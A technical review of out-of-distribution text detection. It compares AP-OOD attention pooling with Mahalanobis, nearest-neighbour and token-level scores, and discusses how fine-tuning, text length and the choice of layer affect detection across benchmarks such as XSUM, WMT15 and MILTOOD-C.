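Text anomaly detection methods used learned attention over tokens before AP-OOD. *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024) describes Context Vector Data Description, a 2019 method in which each attention head pools the word vectors of a sentence into one vector and has its own learned "context vector". *DATE* (2021) explains these context vectors as topic centers, with training keeping normal texts close to them and anomalous texts lying farther away on average. AP-OOD's contribution is to put this kind of pooling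 inside the Mahalanobis distance.

### Large gains on news summaries

The main test used PEGASUS-large, a transformer with an encoder and a decoder, trained to summarize BBC news articles from the XSUM dataset. The detectors were fitted on 100,000 of these articles. The unfamiliar texts were news from CNN and the Daily Mail, news from 38 publishers (Newsroom), Reddit posts and casual dialogues (Samsum). On the input side, meaning the encoder's vectors for the text to be summarized, *AP-OOD* reports the following FPR95 values, here the share of unfamiliar texts wrongly accepted:

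| Detector | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Samsum | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest neighbor | 99.39% | 88.49% | 51.26% | 3.09% | 60.56% |
| Mahalanobis | 92.16% | 64.02% | 2.43% | 0.17% | 39.69% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.20% | 36.05% | 0.39% | 0.72% | 27.84% |
| AP-OOD | 12.88% | 5.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.67% |

Deep SVDD trains a small network to map familiar texts into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new text by its distance from the center. All three methods compared with AP-OOD use mean-pooled vectors. Nearly all of AP-OOD's advantage over Deep SVDD comes from the two news collections, because Deep SVDD already detected the Reddit posts and dialogues easily. Averaging therefore seems to have hurt detection most where the unfamiliar text was the same genre as the training text and differed only in publisher.

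The Mahalanobis baseline may have another weakness besides the average. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that the features of text generators can form several clusters, which a single Gaussian fits poorly. A classifier avoids this by having one mean per class. In the PEGASUS test, however, the nearest-neighbor score, which doesn't assume a single cluster, did worse than the Mahalanobis distance, so the single mean is probably not the main problem there.

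On the output side, where the detectors use the decoder's vectors for the summary it generates, the mean FPR95 was 16.26 percent for AP-OOD and 32.33 percent for Deep SVDD. AP-OOD did worse than Deep SVDD on Newsroom, with 28.18 percent versus 20.67 percent.

*AP-OOD* calls this setting unsupervised because training uses no unfamiliar text. However, it chose the number of heads, the number of queries and $\beta$ by how well each version detected texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. A user with no outliers would have to guess these settings, which the plain Mahalanobis distance does not have. The conference abstract gives a mean FPR95 of 5.91 percent on XSUM instead of 4.67. The ablations also give 5.91 percent for $\beta=0.5$, so the two versions may have used different settings.

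### Small gains on translation

The second test used a small transformer trained to translate English into French on data from WMT15, a translation competition. The eight unfamiliar collections included software texts, the Koran, legal and medical texts, film subtitles and three sets of news or news discussions. Averaged over the eight, the results were:

| Detector | FPR95, input | AUROC, input | FPR95, output | AUROC, output |
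|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis | 80.49% | 0.710 | 84.28% | 0.715 |
| Nearest neighbor | 80.27% | 0.710 | 81.10% | 0.744 |
| Deep SVDD | 83.12% | 0.697 | 85.74% | 0.692 |
| Perplexity | | | 77.08% | 0.723 |
| AP-OOD | 75.25% | 0.748 | 70.37% | 0.774 |

Perplexity scores the translation by how improbable it is under the model itself. AP-OOD has the best averages, but it still accepts about seven in ten unfamiliar texts on the output side and three in four on the input side.

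AP-OOD's gains were also uneven. On legal text, its output-side AUROC was 0.574, compared with 0.642 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.650 for nearest neighbor. The entropy of the model's predictions, which does not use a distance, had a lower FPR95 than AP-OOD on four of the eight collections. The difference was large on the Koran, where the FPR95 was 55 percent for entropy and 80 percent for AP-OOD.

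The texts in the three news collections may be hard to detect partly because they come from the same competition as the training data and so may not be very unfamiliar. On one of these collections, newstest2014, the three older distance scores have input-side AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53, and AP-OOD reaches only 0.56.

### Which settings matter

*AP-OOD* varied $\beta$ on the summarization task and kept the numbers of heads and queries fixed. The mean FPR95 was:

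| $\beta$ | Input side | Output side |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 58.64% | 59.52% |
| 0.03 | 25.42% | 53.87% |
| 0.25 | 3.96% | 33.68% |
| 0.5 | 5.91% | 16.55% |
| 1 | 10.94% | 18.55% |
| 2 | 18.16% | 18.34% |

The first row is the best evidence that unequal weights matter, since only $\beta$ changes, but it probably exaggerates the effect. On the input side, the trained detector with $\beta=0$ accepts 58.64 percent of unfamiliar texts, whereas the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which also averages the tokens equally, accepts 39.69 percent. We would expect this gap if the heads end up concentrated in a few directions during training. The drop from 39.69 percent is the fairer measure of what learned pooling adds.

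On the input side, FPR95 on CNN/Daily Mail rises from 11 to 63 percent as $\beta$ increases from 0.25 to 2, which makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that the method is relatively insensitive to $\beta$ in that range. The rise may be because a large $\beta$ brings the value for the joined training texts close to the largest projection of any training token, which an ordinary text rarely reaches.

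Many heads with few queries worked best. With the total size fixed, input-side FPR95 was 3.61 percent for 512 heads with two queries each, 5.72 percent for 1,024 heads with one query each, and 30.39 percent for a single head with 1,024 queries. Few heads with many queries also overfitted when there were only 10,000 training texts, giving those texts much smaller distances than held-out familiar texts. More data and a larger detector helped, and AP-OOD reached a mean AUROC of 0.994 when trained on all of XSUM with 1,024 heads of 16 queries each.

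The softmax can also weight tokens by their closeness to the query, using the negative squared Euclidean distance instead of the projection. The paper uses this distance in its square example because Euclidean distance tends to work better in few dimensions. On PEGASUS, it gave an input-side FPR95 of 46.68 percent, far worse than the projection's 3.96 percent. The square example therefore shows why averaging can fail, but it is a poor guide to building the detector.

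The method combines the heads by summing their squared gaps. Scoring a text by only its most deviant head, after correcting for the length of each $w_j$, raised the mean FPR95 from 5.91 to 10.50 percent on the input side and from 16.55 to 30.02 percent on the output side. This suggests that much of the evidence was spread over several heads.

### Outlier examples, decoders and cost

AP-OOD can also learn from examples of unfamiliar text. The supervised loss still keeps the distances of familiar texts small, but adds a penalty for every outlier that lies too close. With 10,000 C4 web texts as outliers, the input-side FPR95 on summarization fell to 0.11 percent. A plain classifier trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar text reached 0.97 percent, better than AP-OOD without outliers. On translation, the plain classifier with 100,000 outliers accepted 55 percent of unfamiliar inputs, while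 AP-OOD without outliers accepted 75 percent. Using representative outliers, when they are available, can therefore matter more than the pooling. *AP-OOD* warns that the choice of outliers shapes the boundary, so a detector trained on the wrong ones may fail on the texts it later receives.

AP-OOD also works on Pythia-160M, a small decoder trained on the Pile (a broad mixture of text sources). Its mean AUROC over five unfamiliar collections was 0.867, compared with 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for the Mahalanobis distance. FPR95 improved much less, from 59.25 percent for perplexity to 55.81 percent. On posts from the 4chan forum, AP-OOD raised the AUROC to 0.880, from 0.353 for the Mahalanobis distance, but it still accepted 88 percent of the posts as familiar at the usual threshold. The most unusual 5 percent of the familiar texts must have scored higher than most of the 4chan posts, which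 is plausible with training data as varied as the Pile.

For a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens on one A100 GPU, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds and the Mahalanobis distance took 0.5 milliseconds. The PEGASUS encoder took 28 milliseconds and writing the summaries took about 35 seconds, so either detector adds little to the total time. Rejecting the whole batch after the encoder runs would save nearly all of the total.

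Learned weights are hard to interpret. When the researchers inspected the weights on generated summaries, they found that different heads attended to different tokens, but they could rarely trace a text's unfamiliarity to one token or a small group. The researchers also note that good results on a few datasets do not show that a detector will catch unfamiliar text in general. For large language models, it is also unclear what should count as familiar, because the training data are often secret and come in several phases.

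### Scoring every token

A simpler way to avoid cancellation is to measure a distance for every token and pool the distances. Distances are never negative, so they can't cancel. In the square example, every token of an unfamiliar text is about 2 units from its nearest familiar token, so both the mean and the maximum distance identify the text as unfamiliar.

Token scores can miss an unusual combination of ordinary tokens. Suppose both tokens of a text lie near $(1,1)$. Each is familiar, so the token scores are low, even though no familiar text has two such tokens. The plain average would catch this text because its mean is at $(1,1)$ instead of the origin. AP-OOD would catch it with a head at $w=(-1,-1)$, where the text's value is $-2$ and the training value is 1.93. The problem is smaller in a real transformer because each token's vector depends on other tokens in the text.

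Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection*, built a detector of this kind called TokenCore. It stores the BERT vector of every word in the normal training texts, scores each new word by the distance to its nearest stored word, and averages the scores over the text. For 15,000 training requests of ten words each, it stores 150,000 vectors and makes 1.5 million comparisons to score a new ten-word request, whereas a detector with one vector per request needs 15,000 of each. Approximate search reduces the computation but is less accurate. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) uses a fitted Gaussian at each layer instead of stored words, and sums log-likelihoods, which amounts to adding up squared Mahalanobis distances.

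Cao and colleagues tested TokenCore on text messages with inserted gibberish, restaurant reviews with negative ones treated as anomalous, and sentences with grammatical errors. The AUROC for whole texts was 0.959 on the reviews but 0.586 on the messages and 0.655 on the grammar data. They attribute the weak results to BERT, whose vectors reflect meaning and obscure errors in spelling and form.

### Mean or maximum

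Whether to average the token scores or take the highest depends on how the unfamiliarity is spread through the text. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, and their maximum is usually about 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A nonsense word that raises one score by 5 pushes the maximum to about 5 but shifts the mean by only 0.05, which is too little to detect. If a change of topic raises every score by 0.3, the mean shifts by three of its standard deviations and the maximum by only 0.7 of its own.

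Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SIM*, chose the maximum because often fewer than 1 percent of tokens are anomalous in data such as those of Cao and colleagues. Their detector reached an average AUROC of 0.848 on the same three datasets, compared with 0.736 for TokenCore in their runs. But it also scores tokens differently from TokenCore, and they did not test the mean and the maximum on the same scores.

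Qian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *DiFA*, did make that comparison. Their token score combines unusual spelling and local structure with a measure of how badly a network trained on normal text reconstructs the token's vector. They applied four rules to the same token scores and measured the AUROC for whole texts:

| Rule | Messages | Reviews | Grammar | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.830 |
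| Maximum | 0.895 | 0.971 | 0.706 | 0.857 |
| Mean of the highest scores | 0.871 | 0.973 | 0.769 | 0.871 |
| Learned combination | 0.907 | 0.978 | 0.731 | 0.872 |

The maximum was clearly better for gibberish and worse for grammar, though the grammar data contain only 30 faulty sentences, so chance may explain some of that difference. Averaging only the highest scores did almost as well as the learned combination, which must be trained on artificial anomalies. Better token scores mattered more than the pooling rule. With the mean in both cases, the average AUROC was 0.734 for TokenCore and 0.830 here. Two of the three datasets contain isolated errors in otherwise ordinary text, which favors the maximum. They provide little evidence about texts from a new source or on a new topic, where most tokens may be slightly unusual and the mean should do better.

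### How the maximum grows with length

The more tokens a text has, the higher its maximum is likely to be, even if the text is entirely ordinary. If $F(t)$ is the chance that a familiar token scores at most $t$, and the tokens are independent, then

$$P(\text{maximum}\le t)=F(t)^n$$

Suppose only one familiar token in 1,000 exceeds the threshold. An ordinary review of 19 tokens, the average length in SST-2, then causes a false alarm 1.9 percent of the time. For a review of 230 tokens, as in IMDB, the rate is 21 percent. Real tokens are correlated, so in practice the rate still rises with length, but more slowly.

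A detector can correct for this by setting the threshold according to length. To keep the false alarm rate at $\alpha$ for every text, the threshold $t_n$ for a text of $n$ tokens must satisfy $F(t_n)=(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$. With $\alpha=0.05$, that flags 0.27 percent of familiar tokens in a text of 19 tokens and 0.022 percent in a text of 230. Estimating thresholds that so few tokens exceed takes many familiar tokens, and because token scores within a text are correlated, it is safer to check the thresholds on held-out familiar texts of each length. Qian and colleagues give the logarithm of the text's length to the small network that chooses the weights in their learned combination, so the network can adjust for length.

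The problem disappears if every input has the same number of tokens. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) takes the maximum Mahalanobis distance over the tokens of a robot-control model, which always produces a fixed number of them. It also fits a separate mean and covariance for each token position, which worked better than one set for all positions. Fitting by position is harder to transfer to text, because texts vary in length and positions have no fixed role, apart from those of special tokens such as CLS.

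AP-OOD's softmax also lies between the mean and the maximum in how it depends on text length. If the projections of a text's tokens are Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the weighted value $a_j$ approaches $m+\beta v$ as the text gets longer, whereas the maximum keeps growing. In a very short text, $a_j$ is usually below that limit, so a head can still score a familiar text as unfamiliar because it is short.

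## How well each layer separates unfamiliar text

A detector can compute the same type of score at any layer. To compare layers, researchers keep the pooling and the type of score fixed, compute the means, covariances or reference-text embeddings separately at each layer, and measure each layer's AUROC. A layer score is the distance computed from one layer alone, so a 12-layer encoder gives 12 AUROCs for each pair of in-distribution and OOD datasets. The layer with the highest AUROC on the test data is the oracle layer. Users can't know in advance which layer that is, because finding it requires examples of the texts the detector is supposed to catch, but its AUROC shows how much choosing a better layer could improve detection.

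### The MILTOOD-C benchmark

The broadest comparison for text comes from *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, which introduces the MILTOOD-C benchmark. Earlier benchmarks mostly used English datasets with few classes. MILTOOD-C has 27 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, with 2 to 150 classes. They include film reviews, newsgroup posts, banking requests, tweets and Swiss court judgments.

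The researchers fine-tuned classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on the in-distribution datasets. The out-of-distribution texts come from other datasets in the same language. They left out changes of language because every method detected them easily. They report 180 dataset pairs in one place and 186 in another, but their published list has 176, of which 110 are English, 42 French, 12 German and 12 Spanish.

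The OOD texts always come from another dataset, so their topic, task, style and length usually change together. No pair uses held-out classes from the same dataset as OOD text, so the benchmark doesn't cover the case where fine-tuning helps most. The question dataset TREC appears twice, once with 6 classes and once with 50, and each version serves as OOD text for the other. Every question in the original collection has both labels, so no detector should beat guessing on those two pairs, but they are too few to change the averages much.

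### The last layer against the best layer

For classifiers fine-tuned on SST-2, the AUROC of all three distance scores varied widely from layer to layer. The best layer depended on the OOD dataset and the score, and was rarely the last.

The table gives the average AUROC of the last layer and of the oracle layer. It has two columns for the last layer because the published figures disagree:

| Score | Last layer, overall figure | Last layer, mean of 24 datasets | Oracle layer |
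|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Maximum cosine | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Rank-weighted depth | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Always using the last layer reduces overall performance by 0.03 with the Mahalanobis distance, 0.05 with maximum cosine and 0.24 with depth. The last layer is rarely the best, but with the Mahalanobis distance it is usually close to it.

The overall figures may overstate how well the last layer performs, however. They equal the averages for the English pairs alone, and the tables of averages for the other three languages have no row for the last layer. The oracle's averages may therefore cover a different set of pairs. A separate breakdown gives last-layer results for 24 in-distribution datasets in all four languages, and the middle column is their simple average. The nine English datasets in the breakdown also average 0.80 with the Mahalanobis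 distance, so language doesn't explain the disagreement. If the breakdown is right, knowing the best layer raises the average for that score by about 0.15 rather than 0.03. Results in the breakdown also vary widely between datasets. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance scored 0.99 for German court judgments and 0.61 for German tweets.

The oracle's figures are slightly too high because the highest of 12 noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. With 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar texts and a true AUROC of 0.92, the standard error of one measurement is about 0.009. If all 12 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measurement would exceed the true value by about 0.015 on average. The layers process the same texts, so their errors are correlated and the real excess is smaller. This excess could explain part of a gain of 0.03 but is too small to explain a gain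 of 0.24.

### Unfamiliar text stands out early

In a smaller study, *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked more closely at where in the network unfamiliar text becomes detectable. They used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on IMDB, SST-2 or AG-News (news articles on four topics). The OOD texts for each classifier came from the other two datasets and from Yelp restaurant reviews. At every layer, they fitted one Gaussian per class, with a shared covariance, to 4,000 training texts per class, and scored each new text by its highest log-likelihood under these Gaussians. Within a layer, this gives exactly the same ranking as the Mahalanobis distance with its sign flipped.

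OOD texts stood out from the first layer, and layer 2 separated them best for every combination of datasets, with a lowest AUROC of about 0.85. What happened deeper in the network depended on the text. In the IMDB classifier, the SST-2 and Yelp reviews came to resemble the familiar reviews, while the news articles stayed distinct. This is plausible, since a classifier of film reviews can also sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative. (One sentence in the appendix says that early layers are generally harder, but this conflicts with the main text and with the choice of layer 2 for the final detector.)

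The encoder's design helps explain why the signal appears so early. Before the first layer, the CLS vector is the same for every text, so it can't distinguish one text from another. The first layer adds weighted averages of vectors computed from the starting token vectors, which reflect only each token's identity and position. The CLS vector after layer 1 is therefore close to a weighted summary of the words in the text, and a new source usually has a different vocabulary.

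But vocabulary is probably only part of the explanation. Chiang and Lee also represented each text by its word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, and measured its cosine similarity to the average training text. In most pairs, the OOD texts were clearly less similar to that average than new familiar texts were. But with SST-2 as the familiar data, news articles were about as similar to it as new film reviews were, and with AG-News as the familiar data, IMDB reviews could be more similar than new AG-News articles. Layer 2 of BERT still reached AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.93 on these two pairs, so it must reflect something that this comparison misses, perhaps word order, punctuation or length. Similarity to a single average is also a crude test of vocabulary, so a better test might have separated the texts.

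Adversarial texts showed the opposite pattern. A program makes them by replacing some words in a familiar text, usually fewer than a quarter, with synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. They looked like ordinary texts through the first nine layers, and the AUROC rose sharply from layer 10. The last layer was usually the best, with AUROCs of at least 0.8 for two of the four attacks and at least 0.7 for a third. Synonyms hardly change a text's general wording, so the early layers have little to detect. The attack also keeps only texts that change the classifier's answer, so they are bound to be unusual near the classifier's output.

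Layer 2 is not the right choice for every kind of anomaly. All the OOD texts in this study came from a different source than the training data, and early layers should separate texts by source most easily.

### What fine-tuning does to the last layer

The last layer can separate sources almost perfectly before fine-tuning, so its position doesn't explain its weakness. Uppaal and colleagues use the CLS vector from the last transformer layer of RoBERTa-base, before the classifier's own layers. They call this the "penultimate layer". With 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data and seven other datasets as OOD text, the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs between 0.990 and 1.000 before fine-tuning and between 0.945 and 0.981 afterwards. The average share of OOD texts wrongly accepted rose from 0.2 to 19 percent.

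These near-perfect results depend partly on the choice of model. Chen and colleagues (2023) tested three encoders on four dataset pairs that differ in source or style but not in task. Before fine-tuning, the last layer of RoBERTa-base wrongly accepted 30 percent of OOD texts, compared with 61 percent for BERT-base and 59 percent for RoBERTa-large. Fine-tuning raised this error rate to between 81 and 85 percent for all three.

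The damage can continue after the classifier has stopped improving. With IMDB as the familiar data and SST-2 as OOD text, Uppaal and colleagues tracked accuracy and detection over ten epochs:

| Fine-tuning on IMDB | Classification accuracy | SST-2 texts wrongly accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 50.0% | 0.4% |
| 1 epoch | 93.8% | 25.4% |
| 10 epochs | 93.9% | 61.8% |

Training for nine more epochs after the first barely improved accuracy and more than doubled the detection error. On 20 Newsgroups, however, stopping after the first epoch would have left accuracy at 79 percent, compared with 86 percent after the tenth.

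Fine-tuning first spread the last-layer vectors of familiar texts into many directions, then tightened each class. Before fine-tuning, the mean vectors of the 20 newsgroups were only 1.5 degrees apart on average, and a typical text was 4 degrees from the mean of its class. After one epoch, the means were about 90 degrees apart, and a typical text was about 20 degrees from its class mean. Further training reduced that distance to about 14 degrees. The compression people often attribute to fine-tuning is therefore a drop in the variation within a class relative to the gaps between classes, where unfamiliar texts tend to end up.

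Further evidence that fine-tuning mainly rearranges the familiar texts comes from Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*. Instead of a distance, they measure how strongly a small change in the CLS vector at one layer affects it at the next:

$$\phi_\ell(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell}\right\rVert_F^2$$

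This is the sum of the squares of all the partial derivatives, and a low value means a smooth transformation. Jelenić and colleagues found that training RoBERTa and ELECTRA (another encoder) mostly changed the region of the vector space that familiar texts occupy and made the transformations there smoother. The region of unfamiliar texts stayed largely unchanged, although in some cases, such as complex tasks, the transformations there became sharper. They expected the difference to be clearest in the upper layers, because lower layers hold general features that all texts share. This expectation is consistent with the success of layer 2 in the likelihood study, since a layer can place two kinds of text far apart while transforming both equally smoothly.

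With some exceptions, detection gets even worse closer to the classifier's output, as expected if specialization for the classes is the problem. RoBERTa's classifier begins with a dense layer, which recombines the 768 numbers of the CLS vector. When Uppaal and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance after that layer instead of before it, the average error on the seven OOD datasets rose from 19 to 27 percent. The logits, the raw class scores that go into the softmax, come next. On the English pairs of MILTOOD-C, going from the last layer to the logits lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.72 for the Mahalanobis distance and from 0.92 to 0.85 for maximum cosine. A two-class classifier has only two logits, so they can keep little information besides the class. Even so, the AUROC for depth rose from 0.66 to 0.73. On news items from held-out categories, the dense layer also slightly raised the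 AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, from 0.877 to 0.887.

Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the cause more directly by changing how they fine-tuned the model. If fine-tuning does the damage by overwriting general features, preserving those features should reduce it. On the four pairs that differ in source or style, ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base gave an error of 81 percent. An optimizer designed to limit forgetting lowered it to 78 percent. Training the classifier alone first, and then the whole network, lowered it to 60 percent, still twice the error without fine-tuning. So the general features do matter, but training the classifier first also raised the error on new classes from 34 to 42 percent.

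A developer can't skip fine-tuning if the same network has to classify texts well. When Uppaal and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the classifier on 20 Newsgroups, accuracy reached about 61 percent after 100 epochs, compared with 86 percent after ten epochs of training the whole network. The earlier layers of a fine-tuned classifier are therefore attractive for detecting unfamiliar text, because the network already computes them and, in the likelihood study, they still separated sources well after fine-tuning.

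### Vector lengths and uneven spread

Layers also differ in how long their vectors are and how evenly the training data spread across directions. A layer's typical vector length cannot explain the results, because multiplying every vector at a layer by ten changes neither the Mahalanobis distance nor the cosine similarity. But differences in length between texts at the same layer can matter, as they did for the image models mentioned earlier.

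Uneven spread is a more plausible explanation for the last layer's weakness. If the training data hardly vary in some direction, a small error in estimating that variance causes a large error in the Mahalanobis distance. But if this were the main problem, scores that don't invert a covariance matrix should do well at the last layer. In MILTOOD-C's overall figures, maximum cosine and depth both lose more there than the Mahalanobis distance does. In the breakdown by dataset, however, the Mahalanobis distance falls 0.15 short of its oracle and maximum cosine 0.12 short, so poor covariance estimates may contribute. They are a particular risk in this benchmark because it uses a separate covariance for each class.

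Uneven spread could explain most of the loss for depth, because depth uses random directions, which tend to miss deviations along narrow axes. Depth may have done better on the logits than at the last layer because the logits have far fewer dimensions. To confirm that uneven spread is the cause, researchers would have to measure the spread at each layer and compare it with the layer's AUROC.

### Do image models behave differently?

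The MILTOOD-C paper has an appendix of negative results, which includes an experiment with a vision transformer, a model that processes patches of an image much as a text encoder processes tokens. The researchers fine-tuned it on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. The last layer always detected OOD images well, and they concluded that combining layers brought little or no benefit.

Their final table doesn't fully support that conclusion. It compares the last-layer Mahalanobis distance with a method that combines the Mahalanobis scores of all layers. The combination had the higher AUROC on nine of the ten OOD datasets. On LSUN, which contains photographs of rooms and buildings, it scored above 0.99, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 for the last layer. The exception was CIFAR-10, where the last layer scored 0.960 and the combination 0.804. The model was presumably trained on CIFAR-100, which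 has the same kind of photographs but different objects. As with text, the last layer had its clearest advantage where the classes were new but the source was similar. The earlier layers evidently held useful information in this model too, although the table doesn't show whether any single one of them would have beaten the last layer.

More recent work on images also finds earlier layers useful. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used an oracle on ResNet18, a convolutional network, and found that some intermediate layers consistently beat the logits, which are an easier baseline than the last hidden layer. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that how much intermediate layers help depends on the architecture, and that they help especially in models such as CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions.

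The choice of score also matters for images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), adding intermediate layers to the final layer of a vision transformer substantially improved a nearest-neighbor score but not a relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to the whole training set from the distance to the nearest class. The final layer worked best for NINCO, a set of objects from new classes, while earlier layers worked better for textures and for images with noise or blur. But the final layer also worked best for ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in renditions such as drawings and sculptures, so early layers aren't always best for detecting a change of style.

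## Choosing a layer without seeing unfamiliar text

Choosing the oracle layer requires labelled examples of the texts the detector is meant to catch, so it is not a usable method. A user who had such examples could train a classifier on them instead.

Picking the highest of several noisy measurements also inflates the oracle's AUROC. If all 12 layers have a true AUROC of 0.90 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best-looking layer has an expected AUROC of

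$$0.90+1.63\times0.01\approx0.916$$

where 1.63 is the average of the largest of 12 draws from a standard normal distribution. On new texts, its expected AUROC is 0.90 again. The bias grows with the number of candidates. For the 4,095 possible sets of layers the factor is about 3.6, which would give 0.936 if their errors were independent.

Choosing the layer on one part of the labelled data and measuring its AUROC on another removes the bias. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by choosing a layer through cross-validation on the training set, so that the choice cannot favor the evaluation sets. But this still takes labelled examples of what the detector should find. The following rules need less:

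| Rule | Data needed to choose | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | None | OOD text and images |
| Lowest error on a stand-in OOD set | Familiar data and some other unfamiliar data | OOD images; a variant on false statements in text |
| Largest one-class margin | Familiar training data | OOD images |
| Lowest entropy of the scores | Unlabelled familiar data | OOD images |
| First peak of intrinsic dimension | Unlabelled model outputs | False statements in text |

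A rule that uses only familiar data to choose a layer will choose the same one whatever unfamiliar texts arrive later. The best layer depends on those texts, so no such rule can choose the best layer for all of them.

### A fixed depth

The simplest rule is to choose a layer in advance, such as the last layer or layer 2, which worked best for Chiang and Lee. *PARALLAX* (2026) detects hallucinations (false statements by a language model) and takes vectors from 60, 70, 80 and 85 percent of the model's depth. In an 80-layer model, these are layers 48, 56, 64 and 68.

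Using a fixed layer takes no extra work, but the choice comes from earlier experiments and may not suit a new case. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) used the same encoder and score on two types of medical image. Early layers worked best for tissue slides and middle layers for brain scans. *Catalyst* (2026), which used statistics of an image network's activations, found that only the network's final stage separated unfamiliar images well.

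### A stand-in for the unfamiliar data

Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, use a stand-in set of unfamiliar images to choose the layer. At each layer they fit a one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around the familiar training images without using the stand-in images. They measure its error on familiar test images and on the stand-in images, and keep the layer with the lowest error.

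Abdelzad and colleagues argue that the chosen layer also suits data other than the stand-in used to choose it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, four different stand-ins all led to the same choice, the 13th residual layer. The choice changed with the network and the familiar data, but it was always an early layer.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues got much worse results with this rule in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022). They used iSUN, a set of scene photographs, as the stand-in and tested six combinations of network and familiar data on five OOD datasets. The selected layers had an average AUROC of 0.824, hardly better than the 0.820 from using the largest class probability. In one network trained on CIFAR-100, the selected layer scored 0.519 on LSUN, which also contains scenes, but 0.863 on textures. So even a stand-in that looks similar to the later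 OOD data can lead to a poor choice.

The method used to shrink the images may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues (2022) observe that earlier studies, including one by Abdelzad and colleagues, often used linear interpolation, which leaves artifacts that make OOD images easy to detect. Early layers respond to fine detail, so they may have responded to these artifacts. Stand-in texts could be similarly misleading if they differ from the familiar texts in formatting or encoding.

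A variant of the rule exists for text. To detect hallucinations on one question-answering dataset, *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) uses five others as sources. It computes each layer's AUROC on held-out questions from each source and picks the layer with the highest average:

$$\ell^*=\arg\max_\ell\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\text{AUROC}_{s,\ell}$$

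Here $S$ is the number of sources. The choice does not use the target dataset. The same procedure would work for OOD text, with several stand-in collections as the sources. Leaving out one collection at a time would also show how well the rule works on a kind of text that was not used to choose the layer. The stand-ins should include the type of change the user expects, since the best layer for detecting text from a new source can differ from the best layer for detecting a new class.

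### The largest one-class margin

Wang and colleagues (2022) propose a rule that needs no stand-in and lets the layer vary from input to input. They fit a one-class classifier at every layer and score an input $x$ by

$$s_\ell(x)=\rho_\ell-\sum_i\alpha_{i,\ell}\,\exp\!\left(-\gamma_\ell\lVert x_{i,\ell}-x_\ell\rVert^2\right),\qquad s(x)=\max_\ell s_\ell(x)$$

The sum is large when $x_\ell$, the input's vector at layer $\ell$, lies close to the training vectors $x_{i,\ell}$, and the score is then negative, meaning familiar. Far from the training data, the sum approaches zero and the score becomes positive. Training sets the weights $\alpha_{i,\ell}$ and the offset $\rho_\ell$, while $\gamma_\ell$ is tuned using artificial outliers made from the familiar data. The final score comes from the layer with the largest margin on the unfamiliar side.

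Across the six combinations above, this rule averaged an AUROC of 0.897. The gain came from visually simple images, such as textures, house numbers and plain colors. On LSUN, the rule averaged 0.780, below the class probability's 0.822.

Taking the largest margin across layers has two weaknesses. First, a layer's score can never exceed its offset $\rho_\ell$, so a layer with a small offset has little influence even if an input lies far outside its training data. Standardizing the vectors, as Wang and colleagues (2022) do, reduces this problem but does not remove it. Second, false alarms accumulate over layers, as they do over tokens when a detector takes the highest token score. If 12 layers each wrongly flag 1 percent of familiar inputs, independently, the combined detector wrongly flags about 11 percent. The threshold must therefore be set on the final score, using held-out familiar data.

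### Entropy of the familiar scores

*Mysteries of the Deep* uses only unlabelled familiar images. Its main model is CLIP, which places images and captions in one vector space. At each layer, the method compares the image's vector with a caption for every known class, turns the similarities into probabilities, and takes the largest as the confidence score $c_\ell(x)$. For a set of layers $C$, it averages the scores:

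$$c_C(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\ell\in C}c_\ell(x)$$

It computes this average for every familiar image, sorts the results into a histogram with $B$ bins, and calculates the entropy

$$H(C)=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. It then keeps the set with the lowest entropy. If four bins hold 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent of the images, the entropy is 0.17. If each holds 25 percent, it is 1.39. The rule therefore favors sets of layers that give nearly all familiar images a similar score, on the theory that unfamiliar images will then stand out.

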